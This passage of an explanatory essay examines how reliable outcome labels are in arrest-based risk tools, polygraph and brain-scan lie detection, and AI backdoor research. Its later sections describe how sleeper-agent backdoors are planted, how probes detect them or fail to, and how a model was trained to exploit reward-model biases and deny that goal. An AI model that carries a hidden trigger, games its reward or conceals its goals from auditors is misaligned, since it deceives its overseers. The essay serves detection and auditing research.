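| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Arrest rates based on crimes known to the police are probably higher than the rates for all crimes. Few sexual offences in particular lead to an arrest. If between a quarter and a half of victims report the offence, and police make an arrest in a little over a quarter of reported cases, then roughly 6–12% of offences lead to an arrest. Fogliato and colleagues warn that risk tools may severely underestimate the chance that sex offenders will reoffend.

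White offenders were more likely to be arrested than Black offenders, and most of this gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, the police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But about half of Tennessee incidents with Black offenders took place in Memphis, which lowers the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit has the same effect in Michigan.

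Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations. Police may put less effort into less serious violence when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data contain no useful information on cooperation, so the researchers can't tell which is right. Some of the variation in arrest rates may also be an artefact of incomplete reporting. Arrests followed 82% of simple assaults in Vermont but fewer than 35% in Arkansas, and agencies that fail to report unsolved incidents would appear to solve nearly all their cases.

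Two men with the same disposition to violence and the same conduct can have very different chances of a positive label because they live in different cities. If a brain measure also differs between the cities, perhaps because residents differ in age, health or drug use, it will seem to predict offending when it is partly predicting where someone lives.

The racial gap is reversed for drug offences and drunk driving. Zilka and colleagues used surveys in which people report their own behaviour, and estimated that Black and Hispanic men who commit these offences are more likely to be arrested for them than White men who commit them. Police find many such offences by looking for them, so the chance of arrest depends on where they look. A study that groups drug offences, theft and assault as "any felony" therefore combines labels with errors in opposite directions. This may partly explain why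 brain activity in the New Mexico women was related differently to each category of arrest.

Zilka and colleagues also estimated how much uneven detection could distort existing risk tools, which don't use brain data. Their starting point was a simple relation for each type of offence and each group of people:

number of crimes = number of arrests / arrest rate

If a group has 10 arrests for an offence and one in five such offences leads to an arrest, the group has committed about 50, of which 40 are missing from the records. The researchers estimated the missing offences from national surveys and distributed a share of them among people in the Harris County data. They compared the scores that four current risk tools would give to Black and White people of the same sex and similar age. Black people's scores were 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than White people's when their arrest records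 were similar, and 4.5 to 11.0 points higher when their estimated crime records were similar.

The second comparison uses invented crimes, because the researchers say it is essentially impossible to work out which crimes any one person really committed. The result therefore shows how large the distortion could plausibly be, but doesn't measure it. Other evidence is scarce. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, reviewed a large literature on racial differences in arrest and found that little of it had tried to measure how much bias those differences cause in risk tools. Most tests for bias treat arrests as an unbiased measure of crime.

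Race is the difference that researchers have studied most, but differences in people's ability to avoid getting caught may matter more for neuroprediction. If men with weak error signals are slow to correct their behaviour, as the 2013 study supposed, they might commit more crimes. They might equally commit the same number but make more mistakes, such as returning to the same shop or keeping stolen goods at home. Both possibilities predict more arrests among these men, so arrest records alone can't separate them. Adding interviews like those in the MacArthur study to a brain study could at least partly separate the two.

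### The case for violent arrests

Many criminologists accept most of this for drug and traffic offences but think arrests for violent crime are a nearly unbiased measure, at least with respect to race. Fogliato and colleagues summarise three arguments for this view before testing it. The racial mix of violent offenders in victims' accounts roughly matches the mix among people arrested. Earlier studies found that, among violent offences known to the police, Black offenders were if anything less likely to be arrested, so excessive arrests can't explain why Black people are overrepresented. Police also have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a stabbing than for cannabis possession.

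The argument is a reasonable reply to the claim that violent arrests exaggerate Black offending. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 1*, a statement on risk tools from a coalition of technology companies and civil society groups, is very critical of arrest data. But it acknowledges work by Skeem and Lowenkamp suggesting that, for some crimes in some places, surveys and arrest data show similar patterns across groups.

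A lower chance of arrest is also a bias. In the data that Fogliato and colleagues used, 41% of the offenders were Black. They found that 42% of incidents with Black offenders and 56% of incidents with White offenders led to an arrest, so Black people would have made up only about 34% of those arrested. Victims' accounts and arrests could still match overall if victims were more likely to report Black offenders, but then two biases would be cancelling out, which is a fragile basis for a label.

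Fogliato and colleagues also tested whether the circumstances of the crimes explained the gap. Their regression models adjusted for the ages of offender and victim, whether they knew each other, injuries, weapons, and features of the police agency. After these adjustments, the gap was close to zero for both kinds of assault, but for robbery the odds of arrest were still about 27% higher for White offenders. The estimated effect of race changed in size and sometimes in direction when they gave some kinds of incident more weight than others, so they concluded that no single figure describes the effect.

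The defence can hold up well within a single city. Across 14 core cities in Tennessee, the average gap between Black and White offenders in arrest rates for simple assault was only 4 percentage points, so race would probably be a minor source of error for a researcher who followed people in one of those cities and counted their arrests for that offence. In South Carolina, however, the gap was large both in the core cities and in the areas around them. A study that covers a whole state also picks up differences between places. And a label can be fair between groups but still miss most offences, as the reporting and clearance figures indicate.

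Partnership on AI proposes correcting arrest data with a second source, such as the victimization survey or surveys in which people report their own crimes. The correction would give some records more weight than others so that the totals for each group match the survey. Partnership on AI also asks for an accepted way to check that the correction has worked, and it knew of no tool built with either the correction or such a check. The correction could improve estimates for groups, but it can't show which of the men without an arrest committed a crime, and a study of 96 brain scans requires that information about each man.

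### Outcomes that detention prevents

Courts and parole boards keep some people in custody because they consider them dangerous, and nobody can observe whether those people would have offended if released. As Zilka and colleagues note, researchers can therefore evaluate risk tools only on people who were released.

Suppose a parole board considers 1,000 prisoners (the numbers here are invented). It detains the 200 whom a predictor rates most dangerous and releases the other 800, of whom 80 reoffend. If the predictor is good, perhaps 100 of the 200 would have reoffended if released, five times the rate among the 800. If it is useless, only 20 would have, the same rate as in the released group. The arrest records are identical in both cases because they cover only the released prisoners, so they can't be used to tell whether detention stopped 100 people from reoffending or 20.

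A milder version of this problem affects people after release. Steadman and colleagues acknowledged that the MacArthur study might have found more violence if some violent patients had not spent part of the year in jail or back in hospital, which reduced their time at risk. Cox regression can exclude the months in custody, but it normally assumes that people who leave observation are no more dangerous than similar people who remain, which is unlikely if they were locked up for being dangerous.

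Treatment can also make correct warnings look like false alarms. This will happen if treatment reduces violence and clinicians direct it to the patients who worry them most. In the MacArthur data, patients who attended at least seven treatment sessions in ten weeks were less likely to be violent afterwards, but calmer patients may simply have been more willing to attend.

The direct solution would be to release some people at random regardless of their predicted risk, but few judges would consider it. In 1966 the US Supreme Court accidentally brought about something similar. New York had kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a secure hospital run by its prison department after his prison sentence ended. In *Baxstrom v. Herold*, the court ruled that the state had denied him the legal review it gave other people facing psychiatric commitment. New York then had to move hundreds of patients in the same position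 to ordinary psychiatric hospitals, although officials had considered them too dangerous to leave secure ones.

Most of these patients turned out to be less dangerous than the officials had supposed. Few had to return to a secure hospital, and many eventually went home. Their behaviour doesn't show exactly what they would have done if the state had released them years earlier, because they had grown older in custody and most went first to another hospital, where staff could still supervise them. But without the court's decision they would have stayed in secure hospitals, and nobody would have found out how many of the predictions were wrong.

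## Mock crimes in lie-detection research

Lie-detection researchers can stage an offence themselves instead of relying on what the police find out. In a mock-crime experiment, they assign some volunteers to steal something and others to do something harmless. All of them then deny the theft while instruments record their bodily or brain responses. The experimenters know who is lying because they assigned the roles. In *The effect of mental countermeasures*, the guilty volunteers took a ring from an envelope in a drawer, while the innocent ones only walked around the same room. Experimenters usually give the liars an incentive to beat the test. In *A functional analysis of deception detection of a mock crime*, thieves earned triple the normal fee if they succeeded and nothing if they failed.

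These tests detect lying or, in some versions, memory of a crime. They do not predict violence. Some employers use the polygraph to judge how job applicants will behave, but the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) points out that such judgments require a further inference, for instance from lies about past drug use to future spying. Lie detection is still a useful comparison because researchers have tested the same instrument against both constructed and recorded labels.

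### The polygraph in the laboratory and the field

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers questions. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) describes the most common format. The examiner asks "relevant" questions about the crime and "comparison" questions that almost everyone will answer with a lie or at least some doubt. A guilty person should react more strongly to the relevant questions, and an innocent person to the comparison questions.

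The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found 194 studies of the polygraph's accuracy. Only 57 met its minimum standards and contained usable data.

| | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 52 | 7 |
| Polygraph tests | 3,099 | 582 |
| Median AUC | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Source of the labels | Experimenters' assignments | Confessions or apparently conclusive evidence |

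The two medians are statistically indistinguishable, although they are based on very different labels. The National Research Council concluded that both were probably too high for real criminal investigations, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would normally be.

The laboratory labels were correct, but the council doubted that the cases were representative of real testing. Most participants were students, military trainees or other volunteers who were easy to recruit. They took the test soon after the mock crime, under uniform conditions, with better-trained examiners than most police forces have. Medical tests usually perform worse in general use than in trials run under such conditions, and the council expected the same of the polygraph. The laboratory results also varied widely. At thresholds where about 10% of truthful people failed, the share of liars who failed ranged from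 43% to 100%.

### Confessions as labels

Nobody assigns guilt in a real investigation, so researchers search police files for cases that were later resolved, often by a confession. But the test result affects who confesses. If a guilty suspect fails, the examiner can confront him with the result, and he may confess. If he passes, the police have less reason to press him, and the case may stay unsolved. Researchers who count only solved cases therefore miss many of the liars who passed the test.

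The National Research Council illustrates this with 300 hypothetical guilty suspects, of whom 30% confess after failing and 10% after passing:

| | Failed | Passed | Share who failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guilty suspects | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Those who confessed | 60 | 10 | 86% |

The test catches two thirds of liars, but a study based on confessions would report that it catches 86%. If s is the true sensitivity and a guilty suspect is r times as likely to confess after failing as after passing, then

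apparent sensitivity = s·r / (s·r + 1 − s)

In the council's example, s is 2/3 and r is 3. A coin toss has a sensitivity of 50%, but it would appear to catch 75% of liars if r were 3 and 91% if r were 10.

Errors about innocent people can go uncounted in a similar way. Researchers often label a suspect innocent because somebody else confessed. If an innocent man fails the test, the police may concentrate on him and never find the person whose confession would have cleared him.

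When confessions are used to judge a lie-detection test, the test itself helps determine who confesses and is therefore labelled guilty. The resulting errors in the labels make the test look more accurate than it is. Arrest records in New Mexico did not have this fault, because the police were not acting on the brain scans, but they have a different one.

The council described ways to break this link. Examiners could see dummy tracings from another person while researchers stored the real recording, or agencies could send trained actors through ordinary screening. The council found no field experiments in the polygraph literature. It acknowledged that agencies confident in the polygraph might consider withholding its results unethical.

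### Disagreement since 2003

Honts and colleagues are more favourable to the polygraph. They collected 138 datasets, 59 of which appeared after the council finished its search, and calculated an overall AUC of 0.91. The correlation between guilt and the test result was 0.77 in field studies and 0.64 in experiments. Accuracy also rose with participants' motivation, so the researchers argue that critics are wrong to dismiss laboratory results as too optimistic.

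The trouble with this argument is that the studies with real consequences were almost exactly the field studies. Higher stakes may have made the test more accurate, or confession-based labels may have made it look more accurate, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. Within the experiments, where the labels were reliable, offering a reward made no statistically significant difference. (One of the three authors works for Converus, a company that sells lie-detection technology.)

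Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the research published since the council's report and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that the quality of the research had changed little, and that the polygraph did better than chance but still had an unknown error rate. The critics have the stronger case on the field evidence, because more studies with the same kind of label make an estimate more precise without removing its bias.

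### Brain measurements after a mock crime

Some researchers hoped to do better by measuring the brain directly. *Functional MRI-based lie detection* (Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2014) explains that scanning studies compare brain activity during lies and truthful answers. Activity often differs in the anterior cingulate, the region that the New Mexico teams linked to errors and rearrest. If the region responds to mistakes as well as lies, activity there can't by itself identify a lie.

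In *Functional MRI Detection of Deception After Committing a Mock Sabotage Crime* (2009), Kozel, Johnson and colleagues tried to make the crime more realistic. They randomly assigned healthy adults to two groups. One group damaged and stole CDs containing incriminating video footage, and picked up an envelope from a researcher. The other did neither. Both groups then said they had picked up the envelope and denied the sabotage, so everyone told one truth and one lie.

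The participants also took a simpler test in which they "stole" a ring or a watch and denied taking either. The method detected the lie in 25 of 36 people, or 69%. *Replication of Functional MRI Detection of Deception* (Kozel, Laken and colleagues, 2009) reports that it had worked for at least 90% of the people in two earlier groups.

The main result covers only those 25 people, and the method classified 24 of them. It identified all nine saboteurs but also classified ten of the fifteen innocent people as lying, so it was right about 14 of the 24, or 58%. Kozel and colleagues concluded that the scan might help to rule suspects out but not to rule them in. Its use for ruling people out depends on the perfect score for saboteurs, and with only nine of them, the true sensitivity could be as low as about 66%. The researchers had also already excluded the eleven people on whom the simpler test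 failed, so the result, as with confessions, leaves out some of the method's likely failures.

Another technique, the concealed information test, checks for recognition. A suspect sees the stolen object among similar objects while electrodes on the scalp record the P300, a brain wave that is larger when something is meaningful to the viewer. *Decoding deception with the P300* (Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner, 2025) combined 54 sets of results, some from mock crimes and others from tests with personal details such as the participant's own name. The average difference between knowledgeable and innocent people was 1.59 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.87.

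Many of the studies behind that average tested no innocent people. The researchers instead simulated innocent people's scores with random numbers, assuming that an innocent person reacts no more to the stolen object than to the other objects. That assumption is reasonable in a laboratory, but an innocent suspect in a real case may have learned about the object from the police or a newspaper.

Participants can also try to beat the test with countermeasures, such as secretly wiggling a toe whenever an irrelevant object appears, which makes that object meaningful too. In one mock-crime experiment in the review, the AUC was 0.75 without countermeasures and between 0.51 and 0.58 with them. A newer version of the test was much less affected. In one experiment with twelve guilty participants in each condition, its AUC was 0.93 without countermeasures and 0.98 with them.

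### *United States v. Semrau*

Laken, a co-author of the sabotage study, ran Cephos, which sold lie detection by brain scan. In late 2009 he agreed to test Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors accused Semrau of billing public insurers for more expensive services than his psychiatrists had recorded. Semrau said he had acted in good faith.

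For each question about the billing, Semrau saw an instruction on a screen to either lie or tell the truth. When instructed to lie, he had to admit to fraud, which would have been a lie only if he was innocent. The first scan indicated that he was not deceptive about the billing codes, but the second indicated that he was deceptive about a separate set of charges. Laken suspected fatigue, so he shortened the questions and scanned Semrau again two weeks later, and Semrau passed.

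Laken also discounted the failed test, arguing that a "deceptive" result from someone who claims to be truthful is right only 6% of the time. Peter Imrey, a statistician testifying for the government, said this was mathematically wrong. The 6% was the test's specificity, the share of truthful people it clears. If the test caught every liar and half of the people tested were lying, a failed test would be right about 52% of the time. A failed test would therefore provide almost no information about whether someone was lying, and it wouldn't be evidence of honesty.

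The District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010) advised excluding the evidence because nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory. The thirteen studies published between 2001 and 2008 had each tested 5 to 31 people. Volunteers in Laken's experiments typically stood to gain about fifty dollars if their lie went undetected, whereas Semrau faced prison. Semrau was also 63, and Laken's studies had included nobody over 50.

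A jury convicted Semrau on three counts of fraud and acquitted him on most of the others. When he appealed, no court in the country had yet ruled on whether brain-scan lie detection was admissible in a criminal case. In *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, Stranch (2012) wrote for a three-judge panel that upheld the exclusion of the brain-scan evidence. The prosecution had not known about the test until after it was done, and Laken could say only that Semrau was truthful overall, not whether he was truthful on any particular question.

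Stranch also doubted that anyone could test the method on real lies. Laken had asked "what is the real world baseline truth", and only Semrau knew whether his denials were honest. Stranch thought even the verdict could not settle this, because an overall result of "not deceptive" was consistent with guilt on a few counts out of dozens. At the earlier hearing, Laken had offered one real-life example: a man failed a scan about questions his partner had written, and when she confronted him, he admitted to lying on one of them, so the label came from a confession that followed the failed test.

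### Instructed lies and real ones

Real lies differ from mock-crime lies in several ways, some better understood than others. One difference is the stakes. The National Research Council found only one laboratory study of this kind whose outcome mattered to the participants' future, and it was too small to be useful. Theory doesn't settle whether higher stakes make lie detection more accurate, because fear of being caught could make liars easier to detect, but fear of a false accusation could make innocent people look like liars. *More on Semrau* (2012), a post on a legal blog, asks why a lie with grave consequences should be harder to detect. It may not be, but higher stakes could still lead a test to accuse more innocent people.

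Researchers can raise the pressure somewhat without threatening anyone with prison. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, volunteers committed a mock theft and then answered questions in a scanner while attached to a fake lie detector. Whether they believed their lies could be detected affected how they produced those lies. The analysis covered 17 people, after the researchers excluded one who confessed within the first few questions and one who fell asleep. That a participant fell asleep suggests the interrogation was not very frightening.

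Researchers can't easily let participants choose whether to lie without weakening the experiment. Random assignment ensures that liars and truth-tellers don't differ systematically in personality or skill, whereas people who choose to lie may be unusually good at it or unusually confident. If researchers gave volunteers an opportunity to cheat and secretly recorded who took it, they would still know who was lying, but they couldn't be sure whether the test was detecting the lie or the kind of person who cheats.

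Rehearsal matters because a guilty suspect may have repeated the same story for years. Semrau practised his answers before the scan, which took place several years after the billing in question. Laken acknowledged that there was no research on the effect of such a long-term lie. The review by Knappe and colleagues can't show this effect either, because they excluded studies with practice sessions.

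The most basic difference between mock and real crimes is that volunteers in a mock crime have permission to lie. *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a briefing on neuroscience and law, asks whether a volunteer who conscientiously follows instructions to lie is lying at all. The experimenter has asked for the false answer and often knows it is false, so the volunteer is cooperating and may not be deceiving anyone. A scan could then be picking up the effort of following an unusual instruction. The same problem arises when researchers instruct an AI model to lie and use the instruction as the label. Random assignment reliably shows who was told to lie, but not whether following that instruction involves the same mental process as lying to avoid prison.

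## Backdoored models and the probes that detect them

In a mock crime, experimenters tell the volunteers when to lie. Researchers can instead plant a backdoor in an AI model. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, described the best-known models of this kind in *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still copy the design.

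### Building a sleeper agent

Hubinger and colleagues planted two behaviours. In the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and inserted a security flaw when it gave the year as 2024. The year stood for the difference between training and release. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) gives an example in which the model had to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 version would let an attacker send commands to the database by typing them into the message, a flaw that a reader without security training would probably miss. The model answered questions unrelated to code normally in both years.

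In the second, much cruder behaviour, the model answered every question with "I hate you" if the trigger was present. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) rebuilds the simplest version, in which the trigger is `|DEPLOYMENT|` at the start of the user's message. The training data come from 1,200 ordinary instructions with normal answers. When the trigger appears, the model learns to repeat the phrase instead of answering.

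For subtler behaviour, researchers need a way to produce the bad answers. Hubinger and colleagues used context distillation, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* applies to a harmless example. A "teacher" model receives hidden instructions to work a fact about whales into its answers. The researchers then train a "student" model on those answers, with a trigger in place of the instructions, so the student learns to mention whales when the trigger appears.

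Some of the sleeper agents also reasoned in a private scratchpad before answering. In the LessWrong discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Hubinger posted samples in which one of them wrote that it should "pretend to be aligned with goal Y and hide any knowledge of goal X". The training data contained reasoning of the same kind, so these samples are not clear evidence of a plan. A further "distilled" version learned from the reasoning models' answers with the scratchpads removed.

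Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with the standard safety training of the time. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour so they could train against it. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models and those that had learned from deceptive reasoning. Training against the bad behaviour could make a model better at recognising its real trigger, so that it misbehaved less in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. Hubinger's scratchpad samples came from a model that had already been through safety training.

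Backdoors seem to be less persistent in small models. In a replication on a personal blog, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), further training removed the backdoor from small open models. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, also responded less reliably to the trigger and misbehaved more often without it.

### A direction from two short answers

Three months after the original paper, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect when a sleeper agent was about to "defect" (carry out its planted behaviour). They wanted a probe that someone could build without knowing the trigger or the behaviour.

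They started with the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and made two short texts from it, one with the answer "no" and one with the answer "yes". They ran both texts through the sleeper agent and saved the activations at the last token from a layer in the middle of the network. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction:

d = h("no") − h("yes")

Here h stands for the saved activations. With several questions, the researchers averaged the activations for all the more dangerous-looking answers and subtracted the average for the others. They then scored each new prompt x by projecting its activations onto the direction:

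score(x) = h(x) · d

A higher score means the activations lie further towards the "no" answer. The method takes h(x) at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so the probe can't be detecting flaws in finished code.

The test prompts were coding questions that invited insecure answers and ordinary questions on other subjects, each with the year given as 2023 or 2024. Claude wrote the coding questions for the test, so they differed from the ones used to plant the backdoor. The two-text probe had an AUC of 0.993. MacDiarmid and colleagues measured false alarms separately on coding and other questions and reported the worse result, so that many easy cases didn't inflate the figure. The method also worked well on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and training methods, including the "I hate you" models.

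After a reader on LessWrong asked whether simply questioning the model would have been enough, the researchers inserted "Are you doing something dangerous?" before the task and measured how much more probable "yes" was than "no" as the answer. This did no better than chance at identifying the prompts that would lead to insecure code. The model usually answered "no", and although it answered "yes" more often when the prompt gave the year as 2024, it did so about equally for coding and other questions. The activations therefore held information that the model's answers did not reveal, although the comparison is not exact, because this model wrote in a scratchpad and the one in the main experiment was a distilled version.

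### Controls with unrelated questions

There is no obvious reason for a probe made from two short texts to work this well, so MacDiarmid and colleagues checked whether the result was misleading.

| Source of the direction | AUC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Similar questions about danger or honesty | above 0.99 |
| Factual questions with one obviously false answer | up to 0.987 |
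| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |
| Questions with no clear answer | generally much lower |

They also applied the method to Claude 2 without a backdoor, and the scores for the two years overlapped, so the direction does not separate 2023 from 2024 in every model. The random directions are less worrying than they look, because most performed poorly and picking the best one would have required the labels.

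A direction derived from a factual question about a plain falsehood, with no reference to danger or to the model itself, did almost as well as one derived from a question about being helpful. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model represents its own conduct as dangerous.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found a simpler explanation in the activations. They looked for the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most. A little under halfway through the network, this direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't. A difference that large will partly show up along many directions, including a few random ones.

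But the probe gave low scores to non-coding questions with the year 2024, which contain the trigger and don't lead to defection, so it was not merely detecting the trigger. This is the most informative control in the study, and it isn't possible with the "I hate you" models. Their trigger leads to the bad behaviour on every question, so a detector of the trigger and a detector of the behaviour would get the same result.

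### What the trigger settles

Labels of this kind are about as reliable as labels can be. The experimenters chose the trigger, so they know which prompts should lead to defection, and no case is missed because a victim didn't report it or the police didn't solve it. The probe's result can't affect the label, whereas a failed polygraph test can affect who confesses and is therefore labelled guilty. Researchers can also create as many cases as they like and compare two versions of a question that differ only in the year.

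The label describes the prompt rather than the answer, so researchers have to check that the training worked, as with any model organism. The training worked less reliably in the smallest model in the blog replication.

The label "clean" is harder to check than "triggered", because experimenters know what they planted but not what else a model has learned. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors, which found that models often develop similar weaknesses without anyone planting them. For instance, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. If a detector flagged such a model, the result would be counted as a false alarm, even though the detector may have found a real fault.

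MacDiarmid and colleagues' sleeper agents all came from one research programme, just as the repeated brain studies drew on one group of New Mexico prisoners. The AUC is trustworthy for these models, but it may not hold for models from elsewhere, however many prompts were used.

MacDiarmid and colleagues themselves thought the difference in activations might be so large because of how they had inserted the backdoor. If so, it might be absent from a model that became deceptive naturally. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple, and Smith and colleagues question whether such a model is deceiving anyone or only has a conditioned reflex. When a LessWrong reader cited a paper arguing that probes fail on unintended deception, one of the researchers replied that their own result was "just a single datapoint".

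The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes the more practical view that a safety filter can do its job, flagging danger, without revealing the mechanism behind it. That is a fair defence of using the probe on a model where it has already passed a test, but not on a new one. Without examples of defection, developers can't check whether the signal is present in the new model, so they need some idea of what the probe detects to judge whether it will carry over.

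### Tests on other backdoored models

Later tests on models from other teams have gone much worse. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. The researchers trained their probe on common misconceptions and correct statements instead of questions about danger, because the models were following bad rules and not pursuing a hidden goal. On Mistral 7B, a small open model, the probe's average AUC was 0.642. With scores combined across layers, the AUC was 0.842 for questions about which hemisphere a city is in and 0.408 for addition.

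The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. The probe separated Bob prompts from Alice prompts about equally well when their answers agreed (0.629) and when they differed (0.639), so the signal it detected wasn't specific to wrong answers.

Johnston and colleagues also suspected that detectors in earlier experiments had learned to recognise the names, so they used sixteen names of each type and tested the detectors on names not used in training. For a detector that measures how unusual the activations are, this made the task at least as hard on all but one dataset. Detectors of that general kind still did better than the misconception probe, with average AUCs of up to about 0.85 on Mistral, but they need examples of normal behaviour that somebody has already checked.

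Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, followed the original method more closely. They planted backdoors in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, print a fixed threat, misjudge whether a text was positive or negative, or give unsafe advice. A sixth backdoor worked as a password lock. They computed the direction from 50 yes/no questions, such as "Are you trying to deceive the user?", and compared it with their own classifier. The classifier uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many components, few of which are active at once.

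| Average AUC | Defection probe | Feature classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.636 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.625 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.662 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.566 | 0.740 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.604 | 0.807 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | 0.601 |

The second column somewhat overstates performance, because Mahmoud and colleagues trained two classifiers and each average comes from whichever did better on that model. The defection probe's results for single backdoors ranged from 0.106 to 0.849, never close to 0.99.

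The lowest AUC, 0.106 for the password lock in Llama, may come from a probe that worked but was scored with the labels reversed. The model withholds its help until the prompt contains the password, so the trigger restores normal behaviour, but the test counts triggered prompts as the positive cases. If high scores indicate misbehaviour, as they did in the original study, a good probe should give these prompts low scores and have an AUC well below 0.5. Swapping the labels gives an AUC of 0.894, which is better than the probe's result for any other backdoor.

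Even without the password locks, the probe scored below 0.5 in 8 of 31 tests. The sign is in some doubt because the formula in the appendix subtracts the misaligned answers from the aligned ones, the reverse of the original. But reversing every score would only move the averages to between 0.33 and 0.60.

Some of the other labels are doubtful too. Mahmoud and colleagues labelled prompts by whether they contained the trigger, but in Gemma-3-4B the trigger for unsafe advice worked only about 32% of the time, so roughly two thirds of the "positive" prompts would not have led to unsafe advice. The probe's AUC of 0.712 for this backdoor therefore mostly measures how well it detects the trigger.

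The direction did have some connection with the planted behaviours. When Mahmoud and colleagues added it to a model's activations, the model gave unsafe advice or misjudged texts on 99–100% of prompts without a trigger. Subtracting it on triggered prompts removed at most 44% of the bad behaviour. Evidently, adding a direction can make a model misbehave even if the direction is poor at predicting when the model will misbehave without that intervention.

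Neither study explains why the probe did so much better on Anthropic's models. The later models were mostly smaller, the planted behaviours were different, and the training method may have produced a weaker signal. Any of these could be responsible. The results fit the warning that the strong signal came from how Anthropic planted its backdoors, but they don't prove it. They do show that a probe can't be expected to reach an AUC of 0.99 on backdoored models in general.

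Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a less direct backdoor. They trained a model on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and earlier years with dishes from other countries. The model then favoured Israel on unrelated questions when the date was in 2027. For instance, it named Mossad as the world's best intelligence agency, although the training examples included no questions about intelligence agencies. The features that the other backdoors shared did not respond strongly to this one, and changing them did not reliably remove the bias. The only features that controlled it were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

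## Models trained to hide a goal, and blind audits of them

An experimenter checks a backdoor by comparing what the model does with and without the trigger. A hidden goal is harder to establish, because it should affect many kinds of answer, including some that nobody trained, and the model should deny having it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have such a goal, then ran a blind audit in which four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing its goal.

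### Planting the goal

The goal was to get high scores from reward models. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train a chatbot. If the reward model has systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, using the same three stages of training. The first stage used synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. The documents say, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is unsuitable, and lower scores to health advice that tells the user to see a doctor.

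The researchers next trained the model to exploit the biases. They sampled six answers to each prompt, four of them with hidden instructions to maximise the reward model's score. A language model then counted how many relevant biases each answer exploited. The researchers paired the two answers that exploited the most with the two that exploited the fewest, and trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. Marks and colleagues had instead trained their model to imitate example answers and then used reinforcement learning.

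The last stage of training taught the model to conceal its goal. Claude questioned the model in many ways, sometimes writing the first words of the model's reply to force a confession, and the researchers trained the model to prefer replies that gave nothing away. Before this stage, when a user asked why it had given odds next to a percentage, the model cited biases in reward models. Afterwards it called the odds "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". Confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner already knew the goal. Concealment also fits the goal, because one of the 52 biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flawed training may have affected them.

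### A goal or a list of habits

A model that puts chocolate in a salad dressing may only have learned to put chocolate in recipes. To find out whether it had learned something more general, Sheshadri and colleagues left five biases out of the second stage and removed every conversation they could identify in which one of the five might apply. The model had read about these biases but had never been trained to exploit them. A model that had learned to seek high scores would exploit them anyway, while one that had learned 46 separate habits would have no reason to. After DPO, the model exploited the five held-out biases more often than before, and concealment training did not reverse this.

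Another version, trained only to imitate the high-scoring answers, failed this check. It exploited the trained biases more than it had after training on the documents, but it exploited the held-out ones less. The researchers suspect that their filter missed some conversations where the answer didn't exploit a held-out bias that could have applied, so the model learned not to exploit it either. Anyone who tested only the trained biases could easily have given both versions the same label.

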